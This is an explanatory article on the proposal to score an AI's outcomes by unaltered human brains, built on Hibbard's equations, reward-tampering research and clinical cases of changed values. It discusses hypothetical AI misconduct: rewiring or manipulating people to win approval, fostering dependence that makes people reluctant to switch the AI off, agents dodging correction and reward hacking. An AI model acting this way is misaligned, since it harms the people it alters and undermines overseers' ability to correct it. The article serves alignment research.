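# Unaltered human brains as the standard for an AI's values

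## What is the proposal, and what failure is it meant to prevent?

Using unaltered human brains as the standard for an AI's values is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. An AI built this way would rank possible futures by how human brains in their ordinary condition judge them, regardless of what the people living in those futures might think. An AI given the task of producing outcomes that people judge good could, instead of doing this as intended, change the people until they approve of whatever it has produced. The proposal is meant to prevent this. It has no settled name, but has appeared in forum discussions about utilitarianism and, in a more developed form, in Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

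### Values, scores and wireheading

Whoever builds an AI has to specify its values, which means stating what it should aim at in a form the machine can act on. Short instructions tend to do this badly. Hibbard imagines a company whose central AI talks with every customer through a personal electronic companion and comes to understand society better than any human could. Its chief executive, unable to follow the AI's model of the world, gives up and tells it to maximize profits. A human employee given that instruction would balance it against norms such as not killing and not stealing. Unless its instructions included those norms, the AI would respect them only where breaking them reduced profits.

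One way to write such instructions is as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the AI tries to make as high as it can. An outcome is a course of the world that the AI could bring about, including the people in it. Hibbard favours this form because a utility function can express any preferences that are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, one is better or they tie. They are transitive if, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Without these properties, there may be no best outcome. A utility function can also include rules, and its numbers then determine what to do when two rules conflict.

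Hibbard argues that people cannot adequately describe their values with any set of rules, and that an AI should instead learn those values statistically. But a score based on those learned values depends on human judgement, which a capable AI can affect.

The best-known way to exploit a dependence of this kind is wireheading, which means raising a measure of satisfaction directly, without the good that the measure was supposed to track. The word refers to a wire into the brain's reward centre. Animals and people with such a wire will go to great lengths to keep the current on. It is less clear whether they enjoy it, because neuroscientists now distinguish wanting from liking, and the current may produce much more wanting than liking. If we measured the quality of a life by how hard the person would fight to keep it, a life with the wire would score very highly, whether or not the person enjoyed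 it.

### A man and a drug

Suppose an AI has to choose between two options for a man who has never taken an addictive drug. It can help him train for years and then find work he would like, though this might fail. Or it can get him addicted and keep him supplied. Once addicted, he will value the drug above everything else. The scores below, out of ten, are invented.

| Outcome | Score given by the man living in that outcome | Score given by the man as he is today |
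|---|---|---|
| Training, then work that he likes | 7 | 8 |
| Addiction with a steady supply | 10 | 1 |

If the AI scores each outcome by how the man living in it would rate his life, addiction gets a ten and the alternative gets a seven. Addiction is also easier to bring about. The AI has made no factual mistake, since the addicted man really would rate his life a ten, and more intelligence would only help the AI find such options sooner.

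Drugs already do something like this to people without AI. A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, which was on the forum LessWrong by January 2010, described a friend who had been addicted to heroin. The friend had realised that he was failing out of school and slowly wasting away, but he did not care as long as there was more heroin. Asked why the friend had quit, the commenter listed running out of money, almost dying, his mother's interference, a stay in an institution, and naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids, but not a change of mind about heroin. This is one secondhand story, and another commenter pointed out that many addicts recover and that some keep up a habit without the rest of their lives collapsing. The first commenter accepted that not everyone would succumb, but expected later technology to allow interventions far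 more invasive than heroin.

The formal conditions on a utility function don't rule out an addict's preferences, which can be complete and transitive with heroin at the top. If his preference for heroin should not count, the reason has to be how he came to have it.

### Where the worry came from

Wei Dai's post started from a question about preference utilitarianism, the moral view that one should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. A user called DanielLC posed it in May 2007 on Felicifia, an online community of utilitarians. If the point is to make preferences and the universe match, DanielLC asked, wouldn't it be much easier to change the preferences than the universe?

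For a human philanthropist this is mostly a puzzle, since humans are not very good at changing what other people want. Wei Dai put a superintelligent AI in the philanthropist's place. Write *w* for an entire history of the world, and let the AI maximise

U(w) = the sum of the utilities of w according to the people who exist in w.

The AI can affect this sum in two ways. It can improve the world by the standards of the people in it, or it can change which people and preferences the sum includes. Because people who want little are easy to satisfy, the AI might kill everyone now alive and create new people who want less, or it might persuade the present population to be more satisfied with things as they are.

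Some commenters were not much alarmed by the persuasion. One thought that there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade a human, and that advice to enjoy life as you find it has a long and respectable tradition. Another replied that where persuasion failed, the AI would modify people physically instead. That seems right, at least for an AI able to do it, because U(w) has no term for how people came to be content. A different commenter objected that you cannot satisfy people by adjusting their preferences if they prefer not to have them adjusted. This objection works as long as the preferences that count are the ones people had before the adjustment, because a thorough adjustment would also remove their preference against being adjusted.

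Hibbard calls the problem "corrupting the reward generator", where the generator is the human whose reactions supply the AI's reward. He equates this problem with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "perverse instantiation" in 2014. Hibbard's example of an imaginary company also suggests that the corruption might need little or no surgery. Its AI has information on who influences whom, can predict which ideas will spread by word of mouth, and can work out how best to promote them. Hibbard adds that people may not be aware that a manipulative AI is causing their troubles, in which case they could not complain about it.

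The same worry appears in Steven Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), which considers how to motivate a hypothetical AGI (an artificial general intelligence, able to do most of what people can do) that learns in roughly the way a brain does. One candidate is a counterpart of human sympathy, which would reward the machine when people feel good. Byrnes thinks that sympathy alone would produce an AGI that ruthlessly maximises bliss and might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Another candidate is a drive for human approval. In a dialogue Byrnes writes between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist warns that a superintelligence with this drive would brainwash people into adoring fans, then modify their brains so that they could feel more adulation than any human can now. Byrnes hopes to mix in other motives, such as pride in being honest, rather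 than rely on unaltered judges, but he expects even his favourite plan to fail.

### The proposal

The problem in the table goes away if both outcomes are scored by the man as he is today. Addiction then loses eight to one, and the AI gains nothing by making him love the drug. The general proposal applies the same fix to everybody. It scores every outcome by reference brains, meaning unaltered human brains, and disregards the judgments of altered ones.

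The commenter with the addicted friend gave the shortest version, in which the utility function is that of "unaltered, non-digital humans, living today", but immediately objected that this would leave no room for growth and change. "Unaltered" excludes the addict and the wirehead. A brain counts as altered here if it has been changed in a way that disqualifies its judgement as a standard, and people disagree about which changes do that, since schooling changes brains too. "Non-digital" excludes minds that run on computers, which an AI could presumably edit or copy at will. "Living today" sets the judging time, the moment from which the judging brains are taken, which can be long before the events they judge.

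Under the proposal, the reference brains judge the whole outcome, including the inner lives of the people in it, however altered those people may be. A reference brain can count the addicted man's bliss in the outcome's favour, and can also take into account that he no longer sees his children. His bliss is evidence, but the reference brains decide the score. Hibbard separates the judges from what they judge by using a utility function of three arguments, which evaluates outcomes at one point in time from the perspective of humans at another.

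An AI designer can have people judge the right thing but fail to protect their judgment from the AI, or do the reverse. An example from Byrnes shows both errors, though he does not divide it this way. Suppose people ask an AGI for a plan to keep a much more powerful AI safe. If the AGI's goal is for them to be pleased with its answer in the short term, their judgment may be sound, but they are judging how convincing the plan is, and people do find wrong plans convincing. If its goal is for them to be pleased ultimately, their verdict comes late enough to reflect how the plan turned out. But by then the AGI has had years to manipulate them, and Byrnes expects it to try to take over the world and brainwash them.

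Some people doubt that wireheading would be a failure. One commenter under Wei Dai's post asked what was wrong with it if someone had solved the health and social problems that come with heroin, and saw no harm in large parts of humanity choosing pleasure forever. The proposal does not require wireheading to be bad. If unaltered people with a fair idea of what such a life involves judged it the best outcome available, an AI that followed their judgement would bring it about. The proposal only excludes the judgement of people who are already wireheads. Another commenter guessed that unaltered people would reject wireheading, because bookshops sell far more books on resisting temptation than on being content with being fat or poor. This is thin evidence, but it does suggest that people who want to change their own preferences mostly want to change them in the opposite direction from wireheading.

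### Neither a ban on changing people nor a lock on the AI's reward

It would be natural to take the proposal for a rule against altering people. It is both looser and stricter than that. Under a strict ban an AI could not give an addict naltrexone, or perhaps teach a child to read. One commenter under the same post pointed out that satisfying someone's preferences may unavoidably change them, so a ban might leave the AI with very little that it could do for anyone. An AI that answers to reference brains may change people wherever those brains judge the result to be better. Another commenter, sketching a similar rule, gave the case of an AI that must decide whether to industrialise a primitive tribe. It should decide by the values that the tribe holds beforehand, even though industry will change those values. (In that sketch, later decisions then go by the new values, which the version with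 judges "living today" would not allow.)

Unlike a ban on drugs and brain surgery, the proposal gives people no separate protection from changes they would refuse if the reference brains approve of the outcome. But it is stricter than a ban about influence that breaks no rule. A ban still lets an AI earn a high score through flattery and propaganda. If the score comes from brains that the flattery never reached, the enthusiasm it produces doesn't raise the score, except to the extent that those brains value such enthusiasm.

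Protecting the AI's own reward signal is a separate problem. An AI could wirehead itself by feeding itself false observations or by overwriting the place where its score is stored. Hibbard calls a problem of this kind self-delusion and argues that a model-based utility function avoids it. Such a function computes the score from the AI's model of the world, so the AI gains nothing by fooling its own sensors. But an accurate model does not stop the AI from addicting the man to the drug, because the model would correctly represent him as someone who now gives his life a ten.

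The opposite gap appears in a joke from the discussion of Wei Dai's post. An AI tries to persuade humanity that all is well, finds that it is not clever enough, and builds a cleverer AI to advise it. The cleverer AI modifies its maker to be perfectly satisfied with the way things are. With the task complete, both AIs shut down and leave humanity as it was. Every human brain in the story is still unaltered and fit to serve as a judge, but no AI is left running to act on the judgment.

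## How can a utility function be written so that altering people earns nothing?

Hibbard writes the proposal as equations, first in a version that fails and then in the one he recommends. In both, an AI asks simulated people to rate possible futures. The first version simulates people as they will be in the future they are rating, and Hibbard repairs it by simulating the same people as they are now.

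### One agent learns and another acts

Hibbard starts from the problem that only a powerful AI could learn human values accurately, but a powerful AI isn't safe to run until it has learned them. So he splits the work between two agents. The first, π_model, takes no actions and watches people for a period that its designers choose, building a model of the world that includes the people in it. The second, π_act, uses the finished model to decide what to do.

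π_model looks for the model q with the highest value of

P(h_m | q) × φ(q)

where h_m is the record of everything observed so far, P(h_m | q) is the probability that a world working like q would have produced that record, and φ(q) is a starting weight that favours shorter models. There is a difficulty here. As Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already pointed out, an agent learns such a model from its actions as well as from its observations, and π_model may not act. His way round this is to have a large number of surrogate agents, each of which talks with one person and never with another surrogate. π_model learns by watching them. Because each surrogate knows only one person, Hibbard argues, none of them can build the kind of model of a whole society that made his imaginary company's AI dangerous.

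He also proves that π_model has no reason to falsify its report, since the quantity it maximises depends on a record that was complete before it reported anything. This is true more or less by construction. The surrogates seem weaker. An agent that knows only one person could still change that person, and the repair below would not prevent this because any change the agent makes in this period comes before the judging time.

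### Asking simulated people for a number

π_act needs a list, D, of the people whose ratings count, and the designers can simply draw one up when they create it. To score a possible future, π_act runs the model forward to that future, finds each listed person there, and asks them in ordinary language to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. For small children, the simulated parents or guardians answer instead.

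The model is probabilistic, so the same person in the same situation may answer differently from one run to the next. Hibbard therefore takes a weighted average:

u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z′) w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

Here d is a person, z′ is the course of the simulated world up to the future moment in question, and z″ is a continuation of z′ in which d answers with the number w(z″). On the left-hand side, the first bracket says whose values do the rating (those of d, as d is in z′). The second says what they rate (d's experience in z′). If d answers 0.6 in three quarters of the runs and 1.0 in the rest, the rating is 0.7. The score of the whole future is the average over everyone on the list:

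U(z′) = Σ u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) / |D|

π_act then chooses the action with the highest expected total of these scores over time. It discounts later scores, but Hibbard would keep the discount small so that long-term consequences carry weight.

Hibbard would rather have simulated people react to one case at a time than ask real people to write down what they value. Simulated people could also react to far more cases than a real person could get through. His distrust of written-down values rests partly on experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the researchers sometimes handed them the other photograph. Many of the men happily explained why they had preferred the woman they had turned down.

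### The flaw and the repair

π_act can raise these ratings by operating on people's brains instead of improving their lives. Hibbard had run into this problem with a proposal of his own. In 2001 he suggested that an AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He now accepts that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness.

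The formula above allows this because z′ appears in both brackets. Surgery in the future changes the experience and also the values that rate it. Hibbard replaces the first z′:

u_d(z_m)(h_d(z′))

Here z_m is the course of the simulated world up to the moment when the designers create π_act. The rating of a future now comes from the person's values at that moment. π_act cannot later change those values, although it can still change the future being rated.

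Hibbard fixes the list D at the same moment. Otherwise π_act could gain by creating new people who are easy to please, which was half of the problem with the sum of utilities that Wei Dai described.

### Rating a future from outside it

The repair makes the question harder to answer, because a simulated person from today has no memories of the future, while one living in that future can say how life has been going. Hibbard therefore connects two copies of the model. One is set in the present and contains the judge, and the other has run on to the future in question. π_act builds an interactive display of a short stretch of that future, with pictures and sound. The judge explores it, using controls that determine what the display shows next, until the judge gives a number.

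Hibbard admits that looking around a future gives a less accurate judgment of it than living in it, but he thinks it can reveal a good deal about someone's health, freedom and happiness. This method relies on π_act to display the future accurately.

He could have avoided the display by reading the judge's values directly from the model, but nobody knows how to do that. His method needs a model that behaves like the person, without anyone having to understand why it does.

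The complete utility function takes three arguments:

u(h_m, h_x, h′)

π_model learned from the record h_m. The record h_x runs up to the judging time, and h′ runs up to the future being judged. The record up to the judging time doesn't fully determine what is going on in each person's head, so Hibbard averages over the possibilities that fit it. He also averages over the possible states of the future world. For π_act he sets h_x equal to h_m, which puts the judging time at the end of the learning period. He keeps h_x and h_m as separate arguments because a later chapter of the book requires a judging time that can move.

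### Three people and three options

Suppose Ines, Jon and Mara have the same painful disease and are the only people on the list. The AI can cure them, or it can leave the disease untreated and rewire their brains so that they are delighted with everything. The table also includes a third option, explained below. All the ratings are invented.

| Outcome | Rated by the three as they will be | Rated by the three as they are now |
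|---|---|---|
| Cure | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 (average 0.8) | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 (average 0.8) |
| Rewiring | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 (average 1.0) | 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 (average 0.1) |
| Cure with dependence | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 (average 0.9) | 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 (average 0.85) |

If the future brains do the rating, the AI rewires everyone, because rewiring gets the highest possible score and even a perfect cure could only tie with it. When the present brains do the rating instead, rewiring's score falls to 0.1 and the cure easily beats it.

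In the third option, the AI finds a treatment that relieves the pain slightly better than the cure does, but also changes the three patients' brains so that they feel uneasy whenever the AI is not around. Ines, Jon and Mara explore this future today and don't much mind, because they think the AI will always be around and they would like to be in less pain. They rate it 0.85 on average, so π_act chooses it over the cure.

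The repair removes only one motive for altering people, and an alteration can still score highest for other reasons. Whether this result is a failure depends on why the judges don't mind it. If they understood the dependence and accept it, the proposal is arguably working as intended. But they may have approved it without understanding it, because they overlooked the dependence during a short visit or did not realise that dependent people might find it hard to switch the AI off ten years later.

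Judging each moment by a person's values at that moment can give an AI a reason to change those values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models people whose preferences an AI can influence. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who rates the first exposure at −100 but becomes a believer and rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI scores each moment by Bob's values at the time, exposing him gives a higher total than leaving him alone from the third step onward. The AI leaves him alone if it scores every moment by his original values. The table shows the same reversal.

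In their other example, however, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. If he became one, he would come to hate it and would rate each step of his life at −10. An AI that scores outcomes by his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though this replaces those values. Carroll and colleagues conclude that scoring by initial values removes only the direct incentive to influence people.

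These examples are constructed, so they show what can happen, not how often it would. Hibbard's version also adds some protection missing from the Derek example, because the present Derek could see the miserable poet he would become and reconsider. This helps only if he cares enough about being miserable later.

### Combining the ratings

Hibbard gives two reasons for averaging. The first is fairness between people who disagree, since each person can contribute only a number from 0 to 1, which he compares to one person, one vote. The second is that individuals rate things inconsistently, and averaging over a large number of people should cancel out much of the inconsistency. He concedes that adding different people's numbers together has no rigorous basis. But an AI that could not combine them would have to serve one person, and a powerful AI would make that person a dictator.

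The votes are less equal than this suggests. Hibbard notes that someone who gives every future the same number has no influence. By the same logic, a cautious person whose ratings all lie between 0.4 and 0.6 has a fifth of the influence of someone who uses the whole scale. The equations don't specify what a 0 or a 1 should mean.

Maximizing the average can also sacrifice a minority. Suppose the cure would get 0.8 from each of the three patients, and another drug would get 1.0 from Ines, 1.0 from Jon and 0.55 from Mara. The drug has the higher average, 0.85 to 0.8, though it leaves Mara much worse off. Hibbard considers using the lowest rating instead, an idea he takes from John Rawls, the political philosopher who held that inequalities should most benefit the least well off. The cure then wins by 0.8 to 0.55. But Hibbard thinks this rule is politically unrealistic, since even the most progressive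 societies also help people who are not the worst off. The rule also fails if one person is inconsolable. If Mara gives every future a 0, every future scores 0 and the AI has no basis for choosing among them.

His compromise is to put each rating through a function f before averaging:

U(z′) = Σ f(u_d(z_m)(h_d(z′))) / |D|

The function f always rises, but by less and less, so raising a low rating adds more to the score than raising a high one by the same amount. Hibbard likens this to progressive taxation. He does not choose a particular f, and functions that meet his conditions can produce different outcomes. With f(x) = x(3 − x)/2, the drug still scores higher than the cure, 0.891 to 0.880. With the more sharply curved f(x) = (1 − e^(−3x))/(1 − e^(−3)), the cure scores higher, 0.957 to 0.950.

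Hibbard keeps judges who die on the list and sets their ratings to 0. If π_act dropped them instead, it might gain by killing the people who give the lowest ratings. With ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, dropping the third person would raise the average from 0.7 to 0.9, while setting that person's rating to 0 lowers it to 0.6.

### What the equations leave open

The rule about death has a gap. It covers only people who are dead at the judging time, but π_act, as described so far, sets the judging time at its own creation, when everyone on the list is alive. The rule has no effect unless the judging time moves forward. Someone who dies later, in the future being judged, does not automatically get a 0. Their present self rates that future however they like. Most people would presumably give a low number to a future in which they are dead, but a mother who would die for her children might not. It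 is also unclear what she would be rating, because h_d(z′) stands for her experience in that future, and she has none after she dies.

This is part of a larger ambiguity about what the judges rate. When Hibbard defines the repaired rating, he has the judge value h_d(z′), the person's own experience, but he also describes the answer as a value for "the world of z′". If judges rate only their own lives, only Mara can object to her rewiring, and people born after the designers draw up the list count for nothing. If judges rate the whole world, all three can object, and unborn people count as much as the judges care about them. The wider reading is closer to the general proposal, and Hibbard says that a judge's values may be selfish or altruistic. But designers would have to settle the wording of the question.

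A smaller problem is that the judge may not answer. The weighted average includes only runs in which he answers within a "reasonable time limit". If a future upsets Jon so much that he fails to answer in nine runs out of ten, the tenth run alone determines his rating. If he never answers, the formula divides zero by zero. Designers could treat silence as a low rating, but they would have to add this to the equations.

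Hibbard also says that nobody could compute these equations exactly with the resources available in this universe. A real system would have to sample a small share of the possible futures and use simplified models of people, and errors in those models would carry over into the ratings.

### The same change in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, arrived at much the same repair for a different purpose. Their concern was a program that might tamper with its own reward function, the piece of code that turns the state of the world into a number. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the change as a move from

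Σ R(S_t; Θ_t) to Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

where S_t is the state of the world at a future time t, Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time, and Θ_k is the reward function in force at time k, when the agent is making its decision. They call this current-RF optimisation (RF is short for reward function) and suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, for programs that can rewrite their own code. Hibbard's replacement of z′ by z_m does the same thing, with a person in place of a reward function.

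They illustrate it with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A human user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both. An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function has no such reason to step on the tiles. But if it foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, it walks around the user to avoid the correction. It behaves as the designers want only if it plans as though its reward function will never change. It then neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

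For these results, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails badly for human values, because people vote, protest and switch machines off based on what they value. An AI that gains nothing from the ratings of altered people could still gain from how they behave, for instance if docile patients let it finish its work sooner. Present judges might rate a future lower for containing docile people, but if they like the rest of it enough, it could still get the highest rating. I think this is the most important difference between reward functions and human judges, and it means that a proof about reward functions does not carry over to human judges.

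An agent also needs to foresee the effects of its changes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares agents that can rewrite their own goals. An agent that scores the future by the goals it will have then does best to adopt a goal that any outcome satisfies. An agent that uses its current goals, but does not realise that new goals would change its behaviour, is indifferent to rewriting them and may do so by accident. Only an agent that uses its current goals and foresees the effects of changing them will reliably keep them, and such an agent also resists its designers when they try to correct a mistake. This suggests that fixing the judges is not enough for π_act. If its model predicts badly how altered people behave, it might alter them carelessly, even without a motive to do so.

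Current-goal scoring has some experimental support in simple programs. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a learner that checks surprising experiences before learning from them. It trains one copy of itself with the new experience and one without, then scores both copies' behaviour by its current estimate of reward, which stays fixed during the comparison. If the copy with the experience scores worse, the learner discards the experience. In one task, the agent is supposed to move a box up, but it can collect a spurious bonus in a way that moves the box down. Ordinary learners pursued the bonus, while learners with the check did not. Across seven simulated tasks, the learners with the check did about as well as agents trained on the true objective.

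The fixed estimate and the long look ahead both mattered. The check became unreliable when the researchers compared the learner's behaviour only before and after each single training step, because by the time the behaviour changed, the learner's own estimates already favoured the bonus.

The check also depends on the learner starting from uncorrupted experience. In the box task, a learner that started without any bonus-free experience did no better than an ordinary one. Opryshko and colleagues say their method would not fix a boat-racing game for the same reason. If the learner's estimate already assigns value to the boosts scattered around the course, the learner will not reject a policy of collecting them over and over instead of racing. Human judges have a similar limitation. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories at the judging time, an AI that follows his ratings will keep showing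 them to him.

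## Which changes make a brain altered?

Hibbard's equations let any brain on the list judge in whatever state the designers find it, so excluding one like Bob's requires a further test. Since everything a person learns changes the brain, the test can't simply be whether the brain has changed. Carreiras, Seghier and colleagues (2009), in *An Anatomical Signature for Literacy*, scanned former guerrillas in Colombia who had learned to read as adults, and found that they had more grey matter in several regions of the cortex than similar adults who could not yet read. Nobody would want to exclude the new readers as judges because of that change.

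### Five criteria and six cases

Someone who speaks of an unaltered brain could mean any of five things:

1. The date criterion: the brain is in the state it was in on a fixed date. Earlier changes don't matter, and later ones always disqualify.
2. The intervention criterion: no drug, surgery, implant or device has changed the brain, except through the senses.
3. The reasoning criterion: no change has damaged the owner's ability to weigh reasons, or given the owner a value by a route that bypassed this ability.
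4. The endorsement criterion: for every change to their values, the owner agreed beforehand, or would accept the change on learning how it came about.
5. The ancestral criterion: the brain developed in the conditions humans evolved in, which means a band of hunter-gatherers with stone tools.

Consider six people. The first went to an ordinary school. The second is addicted to heroin. The third is a woman taking an antidepressant that has lifted a long depression. The fourth is a man with a tumour in his frontal lobe that has made him reckless. The fifth is a man who for years has heard only state broadcasts, which lie about a neighbouring country and have taught him to hate it. The sixth is a girl who studies with an honest and patient AI tutor and has come to share some of its tastes. Suppose the tutoring took place after the cut-off date and everything else happened before it.

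| Case | Date | Intervention | Reasoning | Endorsement | Ancestral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Unaltered | Unaltered | Unaltered | Unaltered | Altered |
| Heroin addiction | Unaltered | Altered | Altered | Disputed | Altered |
| Antidepressant | Unaltered | Altered | Disputed | Unaltered | Altered |
| Brain tumour | Unaltered | Unaltered | Altered | Altered | Unaltered |
| Propaganda | Unaltered | Unaltered | Altered | Disputed | Altered |
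| AI tutor | Altered | Unaltered | Unaltered | Unaltered | Altered |

The date criterion always gives a clear answer, but the answer doesn't depend on the state of the brain. It counts the addict's brain as unaltered and the girl's as altered. Excluding her matters little at first, because her brain as it was before the tutoring can still judge (how well a fixed date works as time passes is a later question).

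The addict may also matter less than he seems to. Hibbard averages over everyone on the list, so a group that makes up a fraction f of the judges can shift the average by at most f. If one judge in two hundred is addicted, the addicts can add at most 0.005 to any outcome's score, even if they all rate it 1 and everybody else rates it 0. Propaganda can reach far more people. If it leads half the judges to rate the ruin of the neighbouring country at 0.9, while everybody else rates it at 0.1, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A less dramatic alteration that affects many judges can therefore distort the score more than a dramatic one that affects few, though the few can still matter when the AI has to choose between outcomes that are almost tied.

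The intervention criterion gives the wrong result for the tumour. Nobody put the tumour there, so the reckless man counts as unaltered until a surgeon removes it, and as altered afterwards. The criterion could be widened to include any physical cause that bypasses the senses, but that would include puberty and ageing. It would still not cover propaganda, which reaches the brain through the senses, as a geography lesson does.

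The reasoning criterion comes closest to most people's intuitions, but a change can bypass reasoning without damaging it. An antidepressant does not damage reasoning, and may well repair it, but it bypasses reasoning because it gives its user no reasons for anything. Early upbringing also bypasses reasoning, since a toddler picks up loyalties, manners and tastes in food long before being able to question them. The criterion also requires somebody to decide whose reasoning is damaged, which is a dangerous power. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and counted a wish to reform society among the symptoms.

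The ancestral criterion would disqualify almost everyone alive today from judging, including everyone who can read. It would not disqualify someone with a brain tumour, because hunter-gatherers had tumours. Requiring the brain to be healthy as well would bring back the question of what damages a brain.

None of the five criteria refers to who made the change, so the school and the AI tutor get the same verdict in every column except the date, where they differ only because of the order of events. If the problem with the tutor's influence is that the AI might have chosen it to raise its own score, a study of the girl's brain may not reveal it.

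### Gambling, Johnny Cash and a Dutch patient's choice

Doctors have seen values change in ways that test the intervention and reasoning criteria. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that supply the brain with dopamine, a chemical involved in starting movements and in wanting things. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. *Pathological Gambling Caused by Drugs Used to Treat Parkinson Disease* (Dodd, Klos and colleagues, 2005) describes eleven patients at the Mayo Clinic who had recently become compulsive gamblers. All eleven were taking an agonist, nine of them pramipexole. In seven, the gambling started within about three months of reaching the full dose or raising it.

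Eleven cases cannot establish how often this happens. Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, examined 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. They found at least one of these in 17.1 per cent of the patients on a dopamine agonist and in 6.9 per cent of the others. The study did not assign the drugs at random, so part of the gap may reflect which patients get them. Still, roughly five in six patients on an agonist had none of the four problems, and the intervention criterion would disqualify all of them.

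Other patients receive deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain deliver a constant series of small pulses. *A Case of Musical Preference for Johnny Cash Following Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a man of about sixty with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much about music, though he liked the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. Some months after the treatment began, he heard a Johnny Cash song, and from then on he wanted to listen only to Cash. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old records. This new value bypassed his reasoning about as completely as anything could, but it is hard to see why it should disqualify him as a judge. A rule that excludes every brain whose values changed in this way would therefore exclude some harmless cases.

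The tumour in the table also has a real medical counterpart. *Right Orbitofrontal Tumor With Pedophilia Symptom and Constructional Apraxia Sign* (Burns and Swerdlow, 2003) describes a man of forty who developed a sexual interest in children. The interest disappeared after surgeons removed a large tumour from the front of his brain, and when it returned, a scan found that the tumour had regrown. He knew throughout that what he was doing was wrong, but he had lost the ability to act on that belief. An AI that asked him to rate a future might therefore have got a decent answer, while one that inferred his values from his behaviour would have got a terrible one.

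The case closest to the proposal is that of a 62-year-old man in the Netherlands with severe Parkinson's disease, reported by Leentjens and colleagues (2004). With his stimulator on he could move, but he was manic and had little insight into his condition, and mood-stabilising drugs did not help. Adjusting the stimulator to end the mania restored his judgement but left him bedridden. He could live in a nursing home in that state, or keep the stimulation that let him move and live in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors had to decide which state he should be in when he chose. They judged him competent only when the stimulation was not making him manic, so they asked him then. He chose the stimulation and the psychiatric hospital.

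The doctors did what the proposal would have an AI do. While they considered the patient's brain sound, they let him judge both outcomes, including the one in which it would no longer be sound, and they accepted his choice even though it led to the altered state. His choice also shows that someone with an unaltered brain may choose to have it altered. However, he had lived with Parkinson's disease for years, so his brain was arguably already altered when he made the choice.

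These single cases are good evidence that such changes can happen, but doctors tend to write up unusual cases, so we can't reliably estimate from them how often the changes occur. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed the ethical debate about deep brain stimulation in *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* and found that much of it rests on very little first-hand evidence.

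### Does treatment alter a brain or restore it?

The rule that illness alters a brain and treatment restores it depends on there being a state for the brain to return to. The rule would be convenient, since it would keep the woman on the antidepressant among the judges and exclude the man with the tumour until after his operation.

The obvious baseline is the person's own earlier state, which works for the tumour but only partly for the gamblers. Their drug brought their movement closer to what it had been, but made their desires much stronger than before. Some people have no healthy earlier state. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient he called Tess, who had been depressed for most of her life and became confident and sociable on Prozac. When she stopped taking it, she told him that she was not herself. If she was right, treatment had produced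 her real self for the first time.

Antidepressants also seem to change personality, not only mood. In *Personality Change During Depression Treatment* (2009), Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues report a trial in which 240 depressed patients received paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. Neuroticism fell almost seven times as much in patients on paroxetine as in patients on the placebo whose depression had improved by the same amount, and extraversion rose more. So recovery from depression alone does not explain the change in personality. The change may still have been good, but comparing the patients with their earlier selves can't settle whether it was.

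A designer could instead count a brain as restored when it falls within the normal range of human brains. This handles Tess's case, but it also disqualifies unusual people who are not ill, some of whom may see things that most people miss.

Hibbard's judges are simulations, which helps with part of the problem. An AI with a good enough model could simulate Tess's ratings both on and off the drug. Which Tess is the real one would matter only for futures that the two rate differently. It would hardly matter if they differed only on what she would like to do on a Saturday, but the Dutch patient's ratings might differ on almost everything.

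### The history of a preference

A value can also change without a drug, a disease or a lie. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), starts from the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, because it has adjusted to what is available. He asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard for social choices if those wants already depend on what people expect to get. The fox has no desire for the grapes because he expects never to have them, and a utilitarian would therefore see no loss in keeping them from him.

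An AI scored by people's future preferences could use this mechanism without directly interfering with anyone's brain, by taking away whatever is hard to provide and waiting for people to stop wanting it. Fixing the time at which people judge removes this motive, but doesn't correct for adaptation that has already happened. If half the people on the list have learned not to want an education because they are poor, they will rate a future with schools no higher than one without.

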